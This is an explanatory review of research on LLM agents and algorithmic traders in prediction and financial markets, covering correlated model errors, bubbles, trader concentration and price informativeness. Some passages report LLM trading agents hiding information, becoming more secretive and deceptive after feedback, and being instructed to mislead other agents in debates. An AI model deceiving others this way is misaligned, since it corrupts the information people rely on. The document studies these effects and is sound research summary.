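| Hard | 1 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 44.0% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 18.7% | 16.7% |

The third column shows what the last trader would have believed if it had ignored everyone else. At the easy level, most markets went well beyond this, so the agents seem to infer simple facts from prices. The evidence is less clear at the hard level. The median of 0.73 is far above 0.25, but the weakest teams drifted to about 0.75 at both the hard and very hard levels, where the right prices were 1 and 0 respectively. Each level used only one combination of facts, so an agent that tended to buy regardless of its information would move the price toward the right answer at the hard level and away from it at the very hard level.

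At the very hard level, relying on the price would have misled people less often with better models, but would not have given them the right answer more often. The share of these markets that ended within 0.1 of the wrong answer fell from 30.3 percent in January to 10.4 percent in April, while the share that ended near 0.50 rose from 37.6 to 66.0 percent. The stronger models released since April may manage the extra steps, which are not long for a mathematics problem, but the difficulty may be noticing that the market poses such a problem.

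Galanis compares the results with human experiments, in which most people manage no more than about two steps of reasoning about what others think. The comparison is reasonable but indirect, because the people were playing other games and no human teams traded these four contracts.

Markets were not clearly more accurate when they ran longer or when Galanis told the agents to plan ahead. The opening price had no detectable effect on average, but at the very hard level, the worst markets did even worse when they opened closer to the right price.

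Letting agents post public comments didn't help either, although three honest sentences would have been enough to solve any of the four problems. The agents' public comments averaged 40 words and their private notes 83.5. Markets could last three, six or nine rounds, and agents were most likely to reveal what they knew in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even when they knew the market would last nine. Traders A and B didn't become reliably more open on their own last turns, when honesty could no longer hurt them. The agents therefore hid information somewhat as strategic traders would, but they didn't time it in a way that would benefit them.

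Galanis then ran 1,728 more markets in which agents first read a summary of the earlier results. Reading the summary did not make prices more accurate, and the agents became more secretive and deceptive. This is weak evidence that AI traders can't learn from experience, because the summary included facts such as which trading position had been most profitable, but no example of how to infer another trader's information from a price.

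Galanis also compared eight teams of identical models with four mixed teams. Teams with a higher average score on a general test of AI ability made fewer disastrous errors. A wider spread of scores within a team was associated with smaller errors only among the worst fifth of markets. The spread doesn't show how differently the models reasoned, since two models with equal scores can make different mistakes. More importantly, the experiment gave each agent its own facts, even when all three ran on the same model. It therefore didn't test what happens when three copies of a model share one clue and mistake it for three separate ones.

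### Ten copies with the same information

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) studied markets in which the agents had no private information. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, bet on which of two answers was correct for questions from TruthfulQA, a quiz about common misconceptions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so by the effective-number formula the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

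The market was right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for one agent answering alone. Trading brought no visible benefit, but the market's figure had a margin of error of about 5 points, so the gap doesn't show that trading made the answers worse. Market accuracy stayed between 66.0 and 69.6 percent with 5, 10, 20 or 40 agents.

Part of the problem was the trading rule, which the researchers had fixed in advance. Each agent stated its confidence in an answer and, if that exceeded the price, spent a share of its money equal to the difference. Suppose several copies, each with $100, are 95 percent confident, a typical level. At a price of 0.50, the first spends $45 and moves the price to 0.68. The second then spends $27 and the third $19, which brings the price to 0.80. Under this rule, a higher price only makes agents spend less, and they don't consider why it rose. Agents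 that did might behave differently, although they would still have no separate clues to find.

Begin and colleagues trace the correlation to preference training. In this stage of development, a model learns to favor the answers that people or other models preferred when shown several. The researchers compared versions of the same model from before and after this stage:

| Model | Error correlation before → after | Accuracy before → after |
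|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 → 0.80 | 64.4% → 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 → 0.75 | 67.9% → 78.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained at Princeton | 0.18 → 0.64 | 54.3% → 58.8% |

The Princeton result probably exaggerates the effect. The earlier version was right only 54.3 percent of the time on two-option questions, and errors from near-random guessing are bound to have a low correlation. The increases for Tulu 3 are more convincing, because its earlier versions clearly did better than chance.

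The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because all these correlations are between copies of one model. They measure how consistently the model makes the same mistakes. A model that never changed its answer would have a correlation of 1 with its copies, whether it was nearly always right or nearly always wrong. After preference training, the larger Tulu model was ten points more accurate as well as more consistent, which is an improvement for anyone who uses a single agent. The comparison also doesn't show whether preference training makes models from different companies more alike, which matters more for a public market where traders choose their own models.

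Begin and colleagues measured how alike four such models were after training. Errors had an average correlation of 0.40 between different models and 0.68 between copies of the same model. They estimate that ten agents split between Llama and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 would be equivalent to about 2.3 independent forecasters. That estimate seems to assume that every pair of agents contains one Llama and one Qwen. In a market with five copies of each, 20 of the 45 pairs would be copies of the same model, with a correlation of about 0.6. The average correlation would then be about 0.49, and the ten agents would be equivalent to about 1.9 independent forecasters.

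Giving the copies different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert, worked nearly as well and didn't require another model. The roles lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2 percent with roles and 70.4 percent without, a difference well within the margin of error. Making some copies answer more randomly than others lowered the correlation by about as much, but accuracy fell to 66.0 percent.

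When one agent in a group of ten was told to mislead the others, the group reached the right answer more often by debating (74.0 percent of the time) than by trading in a market (67.6 percent). When nine were told to mislead, the market did better, at 59.6 percent against 44.0 for debate. Arguments can give reasons that a price can't, but a dishonest majority can produce arguments for free, while it has to spend money to trade.

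All of this evidence comes from small, older models answering a quiz about common misconceptions, so the correlation could be lower on questions about future events. Copies of a better model would still face the same limit as they do in a vote.

### When a shared mistake supports itself

In a prediction market, traders who rely on a wrong price eventually lose money, because the actual outcome, such as whether a bill passes, settles their bets. A stock's price depends more on what other traders will pay for it later, so a mistake that everyone makes can be profitable for a while and produce a bubble. Economists have long studied such bubbles in laboratory markets where every trader can calculate what an asset is worth.

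Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, ran markets for a stock with an expected dividend of 0.70 per period. Cash earned 5 percent interest, so the stock was worth 14, and traders could redeem it for that amount after the thirtieth and last period. In markets of twenty copies of one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o kept the price within about 1 of this value. With GPT-3.5, the price was off by about 5 and kept rising. In nineteen human markets, the average price was off by about 21. When six models traded in one market, prices stayed close to 14 in two runs but formed a bubble in the third.

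Those models are now old, and newer ones are not uniformly calmer. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, gave 15 models a task in which six participants predict the next price and earn more the closer they get. Their average prediction determines the current price:

price = (average prediction + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the dividend and the 1.05 reflects 5 percent interest. If everyone predicts 60, the price is 60, which is also what the asset is worth. If everyone predicts 100, the price is about 98, so predictions that are 40 above the asset's worth miss the price by only about 2.

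When all six participants were copies of the same model, the price stayed at or very near 60 for three models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini. Five other models produced bubbles in which the price passed 300, and four of them did so every time. For the remaining seven, the price neither stayed near 60 nor passed 300. Human groups had produced bubbles above 300 in five out of six markets. The models that produced these bubbles were mostly of middling ability, good enough to extrapolate a trend, but they didn't calculate the asset's value. One of them, Qwen3-14B, stopped producing bubbles when the researchers switched off its step-by-step reasoning.

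Saxena and colleagues then combined six models in one market, though only two of them had produced bubbles on their own. Bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs, sometimes after 25 calm periods. Mixing models reduces shared errors in a vote, but it made the price in this market harder to predict because the steadier models began to follow the others.

In one experiment, a Gemini 3 Flash agent made predictions alongside five copies of Qwen3-14B. Gemini first predicted 60, but soon inferred how the others were making their predictions and followed the trend. It earned an average of 536 points per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents, and bubbles grew and burst faster than when all six agents were Qwen. GPT-5 Mini also followed the trend, but more cautiously. It earned only 320 points, and its presence made bubbles form more slowly.

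Gemini inferred from prices what others were thinking, as a good trader in Galanis's markets must. But it used this skill to follow a wrong price, because the task paid for predicting the price and offered no way to bet against it. Its training may also have helped, since it recognized the experiment when asked and sometimes cited the price formula, which its instructions didn't contain. In a market where traders can sell, Gemini might earn more by using the same insight to bet that the price will fall. But a trader who makes that bet too early can run out of money before the price falls. A fixed payout date shortens the wait but doesn't guarantee accurate prices. The human traders in the experiment by Henning and colleagues knew that they could redeem their stock for 14, and they still paid far more for it.

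## Prediction markets in which automated traders set the price

The laboratory markets had a few dozen traders at most, and the researchers knew which model each one ran on. On public prediction markets, traders choose their own software, and outsiders have to guess from the records which accounts are programs.

Combined monthly volume on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026, according to figures cited in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026). Polymarket had about 1,600 active accounts in December 2023 and more than 519,000 two years later, The Jerusalem Post reports. Much of the trading has little to do with public affairs. Sports account for roughly 90 percent of Kalshi's volume, according to Asterisk. On Polymarket, sports made up 39 percent of volume from January 2024 to March 2026, politics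 29 percent and cryptocurrency 24 percent (Mancino, Sevim and colleagues, 2026, *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*).

### How much of the trading is automated

Kalshi's public trade records don't identify the accounts. Polymarket settles its trades on a public blockchain, so anyone can see which wallets traded, but they can't tell from an address whether a person or a program controls it. One operator can also have many wallets.

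The clearest sign of automation is the number of changes to Polymarket's order book, which lists all open offers to buy and sell. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) analyzes 30.3 billion updates from 52 days in early 2026, or about 6,700 per second. The blockchain recorded about 9 million trades a day during four of those weeks, so the order book changed roughly 60 times for every trade. People could not have made most of those changes by hand. But a program that revises one offer every second makes 86,400 updates a day and may never trade, so the number of updates doesn't measure how much of the money programs control.

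Trade counts also hint at automated trading. In Kalshi's 2024 election markets, a small group of accounts each made more than 5,000 trades in about a month, or over 150 a day. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, infer that someone who places thousands of trades is either watching the market continuously or using an algorithm, but they can't tell which from their data.

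The share of trading done by LLM agents is unknown. Timing can identify programs that react within milliseconds, but an LLM that reads the news for a minute before trading is as slow as a person. Vendors' claims about "AI agents" don't establish the share either, since the label can refer to a program that asks an LLM for a probability or one that just copies prices from another exchange.

### The accounts with most of the money

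Crane and Strumpf obtained anonymized records of every account that traded in Kalshi's election markets from October 4, 2024, when the exchange first listed them, to election day. The return in this table is after fees and covers all markets. The win rates cover only the two main presidential contracts and count every position equally.

| Trades per account | Share of accounts | Share of dollar volume | Return | Win rate implied by prices paid | Actual win rate |
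|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% | 43.8% | 27.5% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% | 48.9% | 54.9% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% | 48.8% | 51.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% | 51.0% | 55.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% | 51.8% | 50.8% |

The roughly 400 busiest accounts were the only group to make money. Crane and Strumpf conclude that the trades that moved prices most came from the traders whose positions proved most accurate. "Accurate" here means that these traders paid close to fair prices, not that they foresaw the result better than others. Their positions won slightly less often than the prices implied, while the next busiest group's won considerably more often. Crane and Strumpf infer the busiest group's influence on prices from its trading volume, as they did not measure how far each trade moved the price.

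The study shows convincingly that a market doesn't need traders who resemble the voters. About 86 percent of the traders were men and half were under 30. Most of the money came from strongly Democratic areas, yet 60 percent of it went to Republican positions. People who traded only once mostly bet on Kamala Harris, but they had almost no money in the market. Because the price weights each belief by the money behind it, a well-funded minority can correct a large number of biased small bets.

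Two comparisons weakly support this explanation. PredictIt, an exchange that limits each trader to $850 per contract, gave Donald Trump an average chance of 53 percent over the final month, compared with 57 to 60 percent on exchanges without such a cap. Kalshi's contracts on 24 races for the House of Representatives drew only $236,000 in total, and the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight beat the market in 20 of them. The first comparison is weak because Trump won, so any forecaster that gave him a higher probability got a better Brier score in the national race. The second is weak because the House contracts traded for only six days.

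It is also unclear where the busiest accounts got their information. About 92 percent of their volume came from traders who held substantial positions on both sides of a contract. Such a trader can buy at 57 cents and sell at 58 without any opinion about the election. Kalshi's price closely followed prices on other exchanges, and Crane and Strumpf say they cannot tell which exchange found the price first, so some of Kalshi's most active traders may have been copying Polymarket's price.

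The concentration of money is more worrying than reassuring when the traders are AIs. Suppose the busiest accounts have 79 percent of the influence on the price, split equally among 400 of them, and everyone else is right on average. If each of the 400 makes an independent error of about 10 percentage points, their errors almost cancel and the price is typically off by 0.4 points. If all 400 use one model that is 10 points too high, the price is 7.9 points too high. Crane and Strumpf studied sex, age and place of residence, which don't measure this danger, because people who are alike in these ways can reason very differently and programs with very different owners can all consult the same model.

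### Finding the informed minority

Researchers can look for informed traders more directly by watching how each trader reacts to price changes. Suppose a trader buys until the price reaches 70 cents and then stops. A trader who still thinks the contract is worth 70 cents will buy again if the price falls to 60 and sell if it rises to 80. A trend follower would sell after the fall and buy after the rise.

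Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues (2022), in *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets*, applied this idea to markets that ran for a year and a half and paid participants about $105,000. The markets used the LMSR, so every trade moved the price. For each trader, the researchers measured the gap between the current price and the price where that trader's previous trade had left it. They flagged traders whose next trade consistently tended to close this gap. About one in twenty people trading at random might be flagged by chance.

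A stubborn trader with a wrong opinion would also pass this test, so the researchers checked the outcomes too. Prices just after a flagged trader's trade were better than prices just before it at separating events that happened from events that didn't, and larger trades brought larger improvements. Trades by everyone else made prices less informative on this measure, and their larger trades had a larger negative effect. The pattern held in four other sets of markets, where scientists had bet on whether published experiments could be repeated. Galanis's summary is that there is a small informed minority of traders, whose presence is associated with better forecasts.

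A large crowd may still be needed to find that minority. The trader whom the researchers flagged most often passed the test in 64 markets but failed it in 42, perhaps because knowing about epidemics doesn't help much with elections. Unlike someone choosing a panel of experts, the market's operator doesn't need to know in advance who is informed about what. Uninformed traders also provide the money that informed traders win. In the published version, Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) report that flagged traders earned more on average than the minimum that theory predicts for someone with real information.

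An AI agent that keeps pushing the price back to its own estimate would look much like one of these traders. Ten copies of it could pass the test as ten informed traders, even though they all shared one opinion. Checking outcomes would show whether that opinion was accurate, but not how many independent opinions the market contained.

Skill on Polymarket also seems to be rare. LeCompte's *Wisdom of a Few?* summarizes a study of 1.72 million accounts, of which 0.1 percent were market makers, who offer to both buy and sell, and 3.1 percent were skilled traders. These two groups together took over 30 percent of the profits. One of the study's co-authors argues in City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that this minority, not the crowd, makes the prices accurate. However, only 44 percent of the traders who looked skilled in one set of data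 looked skilled in another.

Measures of concentration differ depending on whether they cover the whole exchange or a single market. Across Polymarket's first exchange, which ran from 2022 to April 2026, the top 1 percent of wallets that posted offers accounted for 84.1 percent of the volume traded against such offers (Qin and Yang, 2026, *Polymarket-v1 Database*). In the median market, Dubach found the equivalent of about 32 equally active wallets posting offers. Both findings can hold because a few very large firms could be active in thousands of markets and still face competition in each.

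### Accuracy by volume and number of traders

Mancino and colleagues studied the 1,000 Polymarket markets with the highest volume and could score 679 of them. They ranked each market by dollar volume, number of transactions and number of wallets, and called the average of the three ranks "attention". They then compared the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, with the price one week and one day before the market resolved.

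Their headline finding is that 68 percent of the money was in "well-calibrated" markets, whose prices were off by about 3 cents a week before the end. This is partly circular, because they put a market in that group only if its price was off by no more than 25 cents. The label is also misleading, since even a perfectly calibrated price of 50 cents is always off by 50 cents. Combining their accurate and inaccurate groups gives a fairer picture:

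| Markets | Number | Average error one week before | Average error one day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attention (top quarter) | 171 | 8.4 cents | 4.7 cents |
| Lower attention | 508 | 17.9 cents | 10.4 cents |

Errors shrank by almost half in the last week, and the busiest markets were about twice as accurate as the others. That fits the idea that more traders and more money help, but the attention score combines the two, so it can't show which matters more. The questions also differed, and a market on a candidate with no chance is easy to price correctly however many people trade. All 679 markets were among the busiest on a platform with hundreds of thousands, so the results provide little evidence about small ones.

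Qin and Yang's archive gives a better test of calibration because it compares average payouts with average prices across more than 200 million trades. On average, contracts that traded between 80 and 90 cents paid about 1 cent more than they cost, and those below 10 cents paid about 0.2 cents less. Polymarket's traders seem to overpay for long shots, as racetrack gamblers have for over a century, but only slightly.

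Markets with more trading did not always produce better forecasts. Qin and Yang found that forecast errors were larger where trading was more one-sided, and smaller where the gap between buyers' and sellers' offered prices was wider. They suggest that markets with wide gaps are niche ones that attract specialists and put off casual traders. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, automated market makers that narrow the gap could increase trading without bringing more knowledge into the market.

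Researchers disagree about the quality of Polymarket's prices in the 2024 election. Solimano reports in DL News on a Vanderbilt University study in which 58 percent of the national presidential markets tended to reverse one day's price change the next day. Daily changes on Polymarket were barely correlated with those on Kalshi, even for the same outcome. Crane and Strumpf found that prices on the two exchanges stayed close together. These findings are compatible, because two prices can stay within a few cents of each other while their daily changes are mostly noise. A trader can then rely on the price for a rough estimate of an event's probability, but a program that treats every small change as news will often be misled.

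### When a profit is evidence of a better price

An AI forecasting company that buys a contract at 57 cents when the true chance is 70 percent can expect a profit, and its purchase pushes the price toward 70 cents. Long-run profits from bets held until the outcome is known would therefore be some evidence that the company's forecasts improve prices.

A company's own report of such profits is unverified, however. The company chooses which accounts and months to report, and one that lost money has little reason to report anything. Even an audited profit may not come from better forecasts. A program can also earn money by reaching a mispriced offer a second before its competitors, or by buying from impatient traders and reselling at a slightly higher price.

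Traders' habits can be another source of profit. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, examined 41.6 million trades on Kalshi and found that people bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly end in "no". Market makers profited from this bias, which their trading had not eliminated. They earned twice as much per contract in markets about a single name as in broader ones, although they faced better-informed traders in the single-name markets.

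A company could provide better evidence by identifying its wallets on Polymarket. Outsiders could then compare the prices just before and just after each of its trades, as Bossaerts and colleagues did, and see which were closer to the outcome over hundreds of questions. They would also need to check how soon other traders moved the price the same way. Profits alone don't show whether trading made prices more informative. The same limit applies to a study Galanis cites, in which hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 2 to 4 percentage points more a year than others, after adjusting for risk.

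### Profits from changing the outcome

Some traders made money on Polymarket by moving the Bitcoin price that decided their bets. In February 2026 the platform launched a contract that paid $1 if the price of Bitcoin was higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. A trader could buy the contract and then, seconds before the end, buy enough Bitcoin on another exchange to push the price above its starting level.

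Dai and colleagues found signs of this on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After the contract launched, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50 percent. The increase was much larger when the contract was close to even and a small push could change the result. Part of the price movement then reversed within ten seconds, whereas a movement caused by genuine news would have lasted.

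The researchers classed the 10 percent of windows with the most unusual late trading as manipulated. A side with a 90 to 100 percent chance just before the close normally lost 1 percent of the time, but it lost 34 percent of the time in manipulated windows where the late trading went against it. In those windows, the earlier price may have been a sensible forecast before somebody changed the outcome.

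In about two months, 821 wallets made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The researchers chose those wallets by their profits, so they may have included some lucky traders and can't prove anyone's intent. Better evidence comes from August, when Polymarket began using Bitcoin's average price over a period instead of its price at one instant. Pushing the price during the last ten seconds of a 60-second average has only a sixth of the effect. After the change, the unusual late trading largely disappeared, and wallets that had made $7.4 million in the previous 79 days made $8,000 in the next 79. Some of that drop was to be expected because the wallets were chosen for their past profits, but hardly all of it.

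This kind of manipulation requires speed and money but no understanding of world events. It would not work on a contract about whether a legislature passes a bill, unless the trader could influence the legislators.

### Why errors can last

Traders can also make a market look more informative than it is by trading with themselves (wash trading). Dubach looked for wallets on both sides of the same trades in 600 Polymarket markets. Such trades made up 1 percent of volume in the median market and 22 percent in the worst. These figures are minimums, because the method would miss an operator who used two wallets. Wash trades make volume a poor guide to how many people have examined the price, though they don't necessarily make the price wrong.

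A market with few real traders may have nobody willing to correct a mistake. Someone who trusted FiveThirtyEight's forecasts and traded on Kalshi's House races would have earned 58 cents per dollar before fees, but the average contract had less than $10,000 in it, so there was not much to win. Markets on whether people will achieve goals they have set themselves are even narrower, and few outsiders know enough about somebody's marathon training, for example, to bet against it. *Crowds Believe in You (2026)* finds that these markets overestimate people's success.

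Even arbitrary errors in market prices can last for weeks. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) placed bets in randomly chosen directions on Manifold, a platform that then used play money convertible into charitable donations. They moved prices up by 5 percentage points in some markets, down by 5 in others, and left a third group alone. The experiment covered 817 markets, with an average of 27 traders each, and included only markets where such a move cost the equivalent of $2 or less.

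Prices moved part of the way back during the first week and more slowly after that, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. It faded faster in markets with more traders and more activity, and in those whose question also appeared on Metaculus. A second experiment, with a currency that users could exchange for dollars, had broadly similar results. Larger shocks might not last as long, because an unexplained jump from 50 to 90 cents looks more suspicious than a move from 50 to 55.

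Rasooly and Rozzi explain the persistence partly by what traders learn from the price. In their model, a trader who privately puts the chance at π and sees a price *p* ends up believing

λ*p* + (1 − λ)π

where λ is the weight that the trader gives to the price. After a shock from 50 to 55 cents, a trader with a private estimate of 50 percent and a λ of 0.8 believes 54 percent and has little reason to sell. If λ is 1 for everybody, the price never comes back. It recovers only partly even when λ is zero, by about 40 percent in a simulation with 11 traders, because cautious traders with limited money won't bet enough to undo the shock.

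Bots that searched for mispriced markets already did a large part of the trading on Manifold, yet the price shocks persisted. A bot that compares prices across platforms can't find an error in a market that exists on only one platform. An LLM agent could do better by reading the news and making its own estimate. But if it relies on the market price as heavily as GPT-4.5 did on ForecastBench, its λ is close to 1, and adding a thousand such agents would leave the price at 55.

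## What algorithmic trading has done to the information in stock and currency prices

Correcting a wrong price takes independent research, which can be expensive in stock and currency markets. Programs have traded in those markets for decades, so researchers can check whether automation has raised or lowered the rewards for that research. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz worked out how much research trading profits can pay for.

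### Why some mispricing has to remain

In their model, a share pays θ + ε. Before the payout, a trader can learn θ by spending *c* on research, but nobody can learn ε. The other traders look only at the price. It tends to be high when θ is high, because traders who know θ buy, but the number of shares on offer also varies at random. The other traders therefore can't tell whether the price is high because θ is high or because few shares are on offer.

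Without that randomness, traders could infer θ exactly from the price, so nobody would pay for research. But if nobody did research, the price would contain no information about θ and research would be profitable again, so the market would have no equilibrium.

With the randomness, traders switch between doing research and reading the price until neither group is better off. This happens when

Var(payoff | price) / Var(payoff | research) = e^(2*ac*)

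The left side measures the gap between what research reveals and what the price reveals. It is the variance that remains for someone who knows only the price, divided by the variance that remains for someone who knows θ. On the right, *c* is the cost of research and *a* is risk aversion. A trader with an *a* of 0.0001 per dollar would pay about $50 to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses $1,000.

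A higher research cost widens the gap because some traders stop doing research. Without their orders, the price carries less information about θ, so knowing θ becomes more valuable, until it is worth the cost to those who still do research. Risk aversion also widens the gap, because cautious traders bet less on what they have learned. They move the price less and gain less from any given advantage, so they need a larger one to make research worthwhile.

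The table uses *a* = 0.0001 and assumes that research can explain half the variance of the payoff.

| Cost of research | Extra variance for someone who sees only the price | How much of θ the price reveals |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1% | 99% |
| $500 | 11% | 89% |
| $2,000 | 49% | 51% |
| $3,000 | 82% | 18% |

The last column is the squared correlation between the price and θ. It equals 1 − (e^(2*ac*) − 1)/*n*, where *n* is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε (here 1). When research costs more than about $3,470, nobody does it and the price contains no information about θ.

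The amount of random trading doesn't appear in the formula. More random trading hides the researchers' orders, which makes research more profitable and attracts just enough new researchers to keep prices as informative as before. In this model, a crowd of AI agents trading at random wouldn't make prices less informative, provided other traders were free to take up research.

Every researcher in Grossman and Stiglitz's model learns the same θ, which fits a market full of agents running on one AI model fairly well. They mention that θ can also be treated as a measurement of the payoff with some error, in which case a price that reveals θ perfectly contains the whole error. They also show that trade shrinks toward zero when research becomes so cheap that everyone does it, because people with the same beliefs have little reason to trade.

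### Cheaper research and cheaper copying

AI could greatly reduce *c*. If an agent can do a $2,000 investigation for $50, the price in the table goes from revealing about half of θ to nearly all of it. But the extra research may not be worth its cost to society. *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices* (Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives, 2025) shows that as information gets cheaper, traders spend too much on it and trade too heavily on what they learn.

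Cheap information can also displace better information. *High-Frequency Trading and Price Informativeness* (Gider, Schmickler and Westheide, 2021) describes a model by Dugast and Foucault in which raw, imprecise data become so cheap that traders buy less of the accurate, processed kind. Suppose a $1 AI summary of a company's accounts is right about the main points, and traders who use it move the price most of the way to its correct level. A $5,000 investigation might find what the summary missed, but the remaining profit may be too small to pay for it. The price can end up less informative than it was before the summary existed. However, according to Galanis, a 2025 paper by Dugast and Foucault shows that abundant data make prices more informative, so theory alone doesn't settle which effect is larger.

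The other danger is that AI makes it cheaper to copy people who do research. Suppose an analyst finds that a $50 share is worth $52 and wants to buy 10,000 shares in small lots. If no one copies the analyst, the shares cost an average of $50.50 and the analyst makes $15,000. But if a program recognizes the buying pattern after 2,000 shares, which cost an average of $50.10, and buys until the price is $51.50, the analyst pays that price for the other 8,000 shares and makes only $7,800. If the research cost $10,000, the copying turns a $5,000 profit into a $2,200 loss, and the research is no longer worth doing.

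Yang and Zhu, cited by Gider and colleagues, model this behavior and call the copying program a "back-runner". In their model, the researcher responds by adding random orders to disguise the real ones and by doing less research, both of which make prices less informative. Farboodi and Veldkamp (2017), in *Long Run Growth of Financial Technology*, mention the fear that traders will extract other people's information as a key reason for concern about better trading technology. Unlike a forecaster that copies a displayed market price, a back-runner takes part of the profit that paid for the research.

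### Faster quotes and smaller errors

In early 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began using software to publish its best buying and selling prices. Clerks had been typing them in by hand and could barely keep up. The change took effect for six heavily traded stocks on January 29, for more than 200 others over the next two months, and for the rest on May 27. Trading programs could now see and react to new prices much sooner. Electronic messages, which include new and cancelled orders, rose by about 50 percent in the most active stocks.

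Because the software was introduced gradually, *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) could compare stocks that had it with stocks that did not have it yet. The study covered 1,082 stocks from December 2002 to July 2003. For the largest fifth of companies, the software reduced half the gap between the quoted buying and selling prices by 0.50 basis points (hundredths of a percent). This half-gap averaged about 5.3 basis points over 2001–2005. The study found no reliable effect of algorithmic trading on the smallest companies, possibly because most of them got the software on the same day.

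Prices in large stocks also began to absorb more information without a trade, and the price changes linked to trades became smaller. When the whole market rose, a seller's offer used to stay at its old price until a quick buyer took it. With faster feedback, the seller's program could cancel the offer and post a higher one before anyone bought at the old price.

Economists usually treat price changes linked to trades as a sign of private information and other price changes as a response to public news. Over eight months, the shift away from trade-linked changes probably happened because programs updated their quotes sooner, before better-informed buyers could trade at the old prices. A decline in the research that produces private information is a less likely explanation. The result is evidence about how quickly information gets into prices, and it doesn't show that anyone discovered more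 of it.

*High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2013) used Nasdaq records that identify trades by 26 high-frequency firms in 120 stocks during 2008 and 2009. These firms accounted for about 42 percent of trading volume in large stocks and 18 percent in small ones.

Brogaard and colleagues divided each stock's price, second by second, into a lasting part and a temporary error. In large stocks, an unexpected $10,000 of net buying by the high-frequency firms was associated with a lasting price increase of 0.21 basis points, or about a tenth of a cent on a $50 share. The firms also tended to sell when the price was temporarily too high and buy when it was too low. The same pattern held on the most volatile days.

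This advantage was short-lived. The firms' aggressive orders, which accept an existing offer, predicted price changes for only three or four seconds, while other traders' predicted them for eight or nine. The firms' trading followed public information such as economic announcements, market-wide price movements and imbalances between waiting buy and sell orders. Brogaard and colleagues also cite Hirschey, who used similar data and found that the firms' buying in one second predicted other traders' buying soon afterward. Some of the firms' contribution to prices may therefore have come from anticipating trades that others were about to make anyway.

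In currency markets, programs can correct pricing errors without assessing the economies involved. If a euro costs $1.10 and a dollar costs 150 yen, a euro should cost 165 yen. If it sells for 166, a program can buy a euro for $1.10, sell it for 166 yen and turn the yen into about $1.107. Its trades push the three prices back into line. Brogaard and colleagues cite *Rise of the machines*, a study of algorithmic trading in this market by Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, as evidence that algorithms make prices more efficient through such arbitrage, even though currency programs also tend to trade alike. The correction makes exchange rates consistent with one another, but all three could still poorly reflect the economies behind them.

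### Less information before the news

Earnings reports are a good test of how much traders have found out for themselves, because they release new information on a known date. *Warp Speed Price Moves* (Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev, 2024) shows that the reports almost always make the company's share price jump. The less traders have learned beforehand, the larger that jump should be relative to the price change in the weeks before.

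Weller used this comparison to measure how much information prices contained before reports, using 54,879 observations that each covered one company in one quarter. Prices contained 9 to 13 percent less of the information where algorithmic trading was one standard deviation higher. The shortfall appeared up to a month before the report.

All three studies could be right, even though this result seems to contradict the evidence from New York and Nasdaq. Suppose a share trades at $100, and a report due in a month will show that it is worth $110. In a market with few algorithms, analysts do some research, and their purchases raise the price to $106 before the report. After the report, the price takes ten minutes to reach $110. In a market with many algorithms, analysts expect to lose most of their profit to the algorithms, so they do less research. The price is only $102 before the report but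 reaches $110 within a second of it.

The market with many algorithms would look better in any test that covers seconds or minutes, because its quotes adjust at once and few temporary errors survive. But just before the report, its price is $8 too low, compared with $4 in the slower market, and 80 percent of the month's price change happens at the announcement instead of 40 percent. The lasting price changes that Brogaard and colleagues measured don't contradict this. They count a change as lasting if the price doesn't soon reverse, so a fact that nobody has looked for can't affect their measure. They also acknowledge that their data can't show how other traders would have behaved without the high-frequency firms.

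Gider and colleagues make the same distinction between using existing information and acquiring more, and tested it over much longer periods. They examined how well share prices in 18 stock markets predict companies' cash flows one to five years later. High-frequency trading began in 13 of these markets between about 2003 and 2009. It never became common in the other five (Seoul, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Singapore and Hong Kong), where trading rules, taxes or fees made it impractical.

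After high-frequency trading began, prices became worse at predicting cash flows. Price informativeness fell by at least half a standard deviation for horizons of two years or more, and by 0.71 standard deviations at five years. The decline was larger for big companies, which high-frequency traders prefer, and for young and fast-growing companies, which are hard to value. Mutual funds also traded less actively and held portfolios closer to the market average, as one would expect if they were doing less research.

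These effects are large, but their exact size is uncertain. The start dates are estimated from changes in cancelled orders and trade sizes. All five comparison markets are in Asia, so anything else that set them apart in the same years could affect the result. High-frequency trading spread gradually, which makes a coincidence less likely, and Gider and colleagues checked that the growth of exchange-traded funds didn't explain the decline.

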